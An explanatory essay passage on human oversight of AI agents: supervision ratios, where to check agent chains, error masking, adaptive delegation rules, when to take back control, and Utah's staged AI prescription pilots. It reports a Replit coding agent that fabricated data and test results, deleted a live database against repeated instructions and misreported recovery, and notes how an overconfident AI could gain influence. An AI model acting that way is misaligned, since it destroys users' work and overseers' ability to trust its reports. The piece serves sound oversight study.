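Eight is an upper limit because it leaves her no slack. If referrals arrive at random, a queue will build up that she can't reliably clear. Under the standard formula for a single queue, a referral would wait about 21 minutes on average with seven agents, and about 9 minutes with six, before she started on it. A customer may not mind the wait, but an agent stopped in the middle of a payment might cause problems.

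The calculation also assumes that the agents refer every case they would get wrong. To find the errors they don't notice, the officer has to check some of the other 190 tasks. Checking 2% of them, again at six minutes each, adds about 23 minutes per agent and reduces the number she can supervise from eight to five.

These random checks matter more as the agents improve. If the agents refer only 1% of their tasks, she could supervise 40 of them by handling referrals alone, but only 13 if she still checks 2% of the other tasks. The remaining referrals will probably be harder than before. If they take 15 minutes each instead of six, the number falls to eight again.

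Nobody seems to know how many agents a person can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues call the question crucial, and cite research on human managers in which the best number depends on the goal and the field. They add that close monitoring of high-stakes work could make an AI agent more expensive than a person. A lender still has to pay for the hour an officer spends each day supervising an agent, even if the agent costs almost nothing to run.

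### Where in a chain should a person check?

Agents often pass work to one another, so the officer also has to choose which steps to check. In the baker's file, the chain runs from her bank statements to the income estimate to the contract, with one agent for each step. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models such chains and recommends correcting the earliest steps first, because every later step relies on them.

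Whether this is right depends on the shape of the chain. Suppose each of the three agents gets its step right 90% of the time if its input is right, and always fails if its input is wrong. Without any check, the contract is right 72.9% of the time. The officer can check one step, where she catches and repairs 70% of the errors, including those from earlier steps. If she checks the first step, the contract is right 78.6% of the time. If she checks the finished contract, it is right 91.9% of the time, because that check covers all three agents' mistakes.

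Checking an early step is better than checking a finished result when enough results depend on that step. Suppose the bank statements feed three separate documents, each of which is right 81% of the time without checks. One check of the statements adds 6.3 percentage points to each document's chance of being right, or 18.9 points in total, while one check of a finished document adds 13.3 points to that document alone. With only two documents, the early check adds 12.6 points in total, slightly less than checking one finished document.

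Early checks also make sense if errors are harder to spot later. A wrong income figure stands out next to the bank statement it came from, but not in a polished contract. And if an agent pays out money halfway through, a check at the end comes too late to stop the payment.

Azevedo also warns that averages can hide a shared weak point. In one simulation, two agents relied on the same earlier agent, and a fourth combined their work. Average quality looked stable, but quality fell by 29% whenever the shared agent failed. Agreement between two agents on the baker's income offers little reassurance if both read it from the same faulty file.

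Azevedo derives a formula for dividing oversight between types of task. If an agent succeeds at a type of task with probability *s*, the amount of work to delegate under review should be proportional to *s*√(*s*(1 − *s*)). This is highest when the agent is right 75% of the time. Below that, too much of its work needs redoing, and above it, reviewers find few errors. But the formula ignores how serious each error is, so a task that the agent gets right 99% of the time gets less than a third of the weight of one that it gets right 75% of the time. The review rule, by contrast, put payments first even though their error rate was only 0.1%.

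The paper's simpler calculation is more useful. If an agent is right 55% of the time and the reviewer catches 65% of its errors, reviewing everything raises accuracy to about 84%. Reaching 80% requires reviewing at least 85% of the work, and reaching 90% requires a better agent or a better reviewer. An organisation should do this calculation before it delegates anything.

### How corrections hide an agent's mistakes

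A lender that looks only at finished work can badly misjudge its agents. Suppose an agent makes an error in 20% of files and a checker repairs 70% of those errors, so only 6% of finished files are wrong. If the lender concludes that the agent no longer needs a checker and removes her, the error rate rises to 20%.

Azevedo calls this *masking*. In the paper's worked example, an agent with a success score of 66.7% appears to succeed 90% of the time after corrections, which makes it look 35% better than it is. The example somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the agent is right 80% of the time and its score is lower because old evidence fades towards zero in the model. Measured against its true accuracy, the agent would look 17.5% better.

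Masking also makes changes in the agent's error rate harder to see. If that rate rises from 20% to 30%, the rate in finished files rises only from 6% to 9%. The lender also can't tell from the 6% how good the agent or the checker is, because an agent that errs 10% of the time with a checker who catches 40% of its errors produces the same result.

Azevedo's remedy is to record the result at each step before and after correction. The lender also needs to know how many errors the checker misses, which it can estimate by planting errors in some files. If the checker corrects 14% of files and finds 70% of the planted errors, the agent's true error rate is about 14% ÷ 0.7 = 20%.

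Masking follows from simple arithmetic, but the evidence for the rest of the theory is weak. Azevedo tested it in simulations built on the theory's own assumptions and on one reconstructed software project, where the reviewer's corrections raised apparent success from 62% to 90%. In the simulations, reviewers catch a fixed share of errors and agents never adapt to being reviewed.

### Adjusting the AI's influence as conditions change

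An agent that deserves freedom today may not deserve it next month. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes changing an AI's influence continuously. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a process it has already tested:

action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × tested recommendation

If the AI recommends lending 10 million this month, the lender's old model recommends 6 million, and α is 0.25, the lender lends 7 million. Averaging works for amounts but not for every choice, since the lender can't average "sue the borrower" and "forgive the debt".

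To choose α, the organisation first updates its beliefs about current conditions with Bayes' rule. Suppose the lender put the chance of an economic downturn at 20% last month. Downturns begin after 5% of normal months and end after 10% of bad ones, so before seeing new evidence it expects a downturn with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 22%. The AI's new evidence puts 60% on a downturn and 40% on normal conditions. The lender multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them:

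0.22 × 0.6 ÷ (0.22 × 0.6 + 0.78 × 0.4) ≈ 30%

Dixon then calculates *Belief-at-Risk* as *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*. *H* measures how uncertain the lender is, from 0 when it is sure to 1 when all conditions seem equally likely. *D* measures how far its beliefs have moved since last time, and *C* is the loss it expects. If a downturn costs 10 and a normal month costs 1, Belief-at-Risk rises from about 2.0, when the believed chance of a downturn is stable at 20%, to 3.3. A higher Belief-at-Risk increases the penalty for giving the AI influence, so α falls. The rule also penalises financial risk, departures from the tested recommendation and the cost of intervening, and accounts for how today's choice affects later ones.

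The rule has two weaknesses that a lender would have to fix. First, it treats the AI's figure as new evidence, although many AI systems produce a finished forecast. If the AI forecast a 30% chance of a downturn, the rule would lower the lender's own estimate from 22% to 11%, because it counts any figure below 50% as evidence against a downturn.

The second weakness is that an overconfident AI can gain influence. If the AI wrongly gave a downturn a probability of only 0.1%, the lender would become almost certain that conditions were normal. *H* would fall nearly to zero, Belief-at-Risk would fall with it, and the AI would gain influence. Dixon's proof that an AI can't gain influence merely by reporting higher confidence doesn't cover this case, because it holds the AI's probabilities fixed. A record of the AI's past reliability could correct for this, but only after some of its mistakes are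 known.

Dixon compared the rule with five simpler ones in simulations. Dixon's rule scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but staying close to the tested recommendation worked better when the AI was persistently poor. The score penalises much the same things as the rule, which gives the rule an advantage. Dixon also replayed historical market data, but no organisation has tried the rule on live decisions.

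### When should a person take back control?

Some agents get worse gradually, for example because their customers change. To estimate when someone should step in, Azevedo suggests dividing the agent's safety margin by its rate of decline. If a lender's agent is 6.4 percentage points above the minimum quality and falls by 1.2 points a month, the formula gives about five months. In simulations, it overestimated the time by about 20%, so the lender should step in earlier.

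Other failures come in bursts. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* describes a coding agent from the company Replit that made up data and test results in July 2025 (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026). It later deleted a live database against repeated instructions, then wrongly reported that it could not be recovered. An agent that relies on its own mistakes may make more, so a recent error can be a reason to take control before a worse one.

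Yan and colleagues model this with a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Suppose an agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour, and each error raises the hourly rate by 0.35, an increase that halves every hour. Each error then directly causes about 0.5 more errors on average. Those errors cause others, so each original error leads to about two errors in total, including the original.

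Suppose also that an error costs 300, a person in control would prevent two thirds of errors, and her time costs 60 an hour. Counting only the errors themselves, taking control is worthwhile when the error rate is above 60 ÷ (300 × 2/3) = 0.3 an hour. Just after an error, the rate is 0.45, so she should take over. If no more errors occur, the rate falls to 0.3 after about 48 minutes, and she can hand the work back. If each handover takes time, she should wait for a higher rate before taking over and a lower one before handing back, to avoid switching too often.

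In the full model, the person also chooses how carefully to check the AI's suggestions while in control, and a learning algorithm works out by trial and error when to switch control. The algorithm sets how likely a switch is at each moment, not its exact time, so it can't serve as an emergency stop. Yan and colleagues regard restricted permissions as the first line of defence.

They used real data only to test whether past errors help predict later ones. In records of coding agents, with 52 errors in the test set, a model that took recent errors into account predicted the timing of later ones better than a model that didn't. The same was true of 9,017 decisions from a benchmark of multi-step tasks. The analysis was exploratory, and the labels on the coding errors were provisional. Errors might also cluster because some tasks are hard, not because one error causes the next. If so, an hour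 without errors would be a poor reason to hand the work back, since the task would still be hard.

All the results about taking control come from simulations, on an abstract score where higher is better:

| Who decides | AI in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, remembering when errors happened | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switches, without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
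| Never switches | −98.1 | −96.0 |

When the person started in control, switching without that memory was worse than never handing over. The best amount of supervision also varied widely with the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 46% of the time under the standard settings, 1% if errors had half as much effect on later errors, and 74% if they had one and a half times as much. A company would have to measure that effect in its own agents before using the model. It would also have to notice errors quickly, because the simulated supervisor sees every error immediately.

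### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is giving an AI more authority in stages. Nolla Health runs an app whose AI can write first prescriptions for acne as well as renew existing ones. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its prescriptions afterwards, every day. In the third, a physician reviews a sample each week. The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027.

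The state describes stricter rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage of such pilots. To move on, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and must not have missed any *hard stop*, a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the prescription or pass the patient to a physician. Physicians then review its work weekly, and later audit at least 10% of it each month. After a serious injury or system failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full review.

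Acne is a sensible place to start under the review rule. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels and may not treat severe cases, so most mistakes should do limited harm. Checking is also expensive relative to the app's price, which starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review). That pays for very little of a physician's time, so the company has a financial reason to reach the later stages.

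Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and its partners (2026) leaves the company liable for harm. The company can't disclaim that liability in its terms of service, and it needs the state's written consent to change its safety protocol. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, questions whether the app also needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration, which a state can't waive.

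### What does a clean record prove?

If an AI makes errors at a rate *p*, the chance that it makes none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate reasonably consistent with a perfect record.

| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
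| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If every case so far is correct, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. So after 100 correct prescriptions, the AI might still get one in 33 wrong. After 500, it might still get one in 170 wrong. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but the lender in the first table could lose 50,000 on a single wrong payment and would learn little from 500 correct ones.

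Under Utah's 95% test, an AI that disagreed with physicians in 5 of 100 cases would pass, although its long-run rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Some of those disagreements may not be errors by the AI, because physicians also disagree with one another. Physicians may also agree with the AI when it is wrong. If reviewers notice only half of its errors, its true error rate could be up to 6% even after 100 cases in which they found none.

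The test on hard stops would be slow because most patients don't have one. If 5% of patients do, 100 patients would include only about five with a hard stop, and an AI that misses 45% of hard stops would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. The state could test this much faster by giving the AI hundreds of invented patients with hard stops before it treats anyone.

These limits also apply only if future cases resemble past ones. Suppose 490 of the first 500 patients are easy cases and 10 are hard, and the AI makes no errors. Its error rate on hard cases could be as high as 26%. If half of the app's later patients are hard cases, the AI could get 13% of all prescriptions wrong, despite the apparent limit of 0.6%.

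Utah dealt with this problem in an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. At first, the AI could work alone once physicians had checked 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 checks for each group of medicines. After that, physicians check a random sample of about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore. The pilot remains contentious, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter about it from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. A lender could similarly require a separate record for each type of loan.

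After a model is updated, its old record is a much weaker guide to how it will perform, even if the cases stay the same. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 2% in an app that writes 200 prescriptions a week, and a physician checks 20 of them each week. She has a one in three chance of seeing an error in the first week. Her chance of having seen one would take more than seven weeks to reach 95%, and by then the AI would have written about 30 wrong prescriptions.

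The company could first run the new version on old cases and have physicians review every answer that changed. If it then returned to checking all 200 prescriptions, it would have a 98% chance of seeing an error in the first week.
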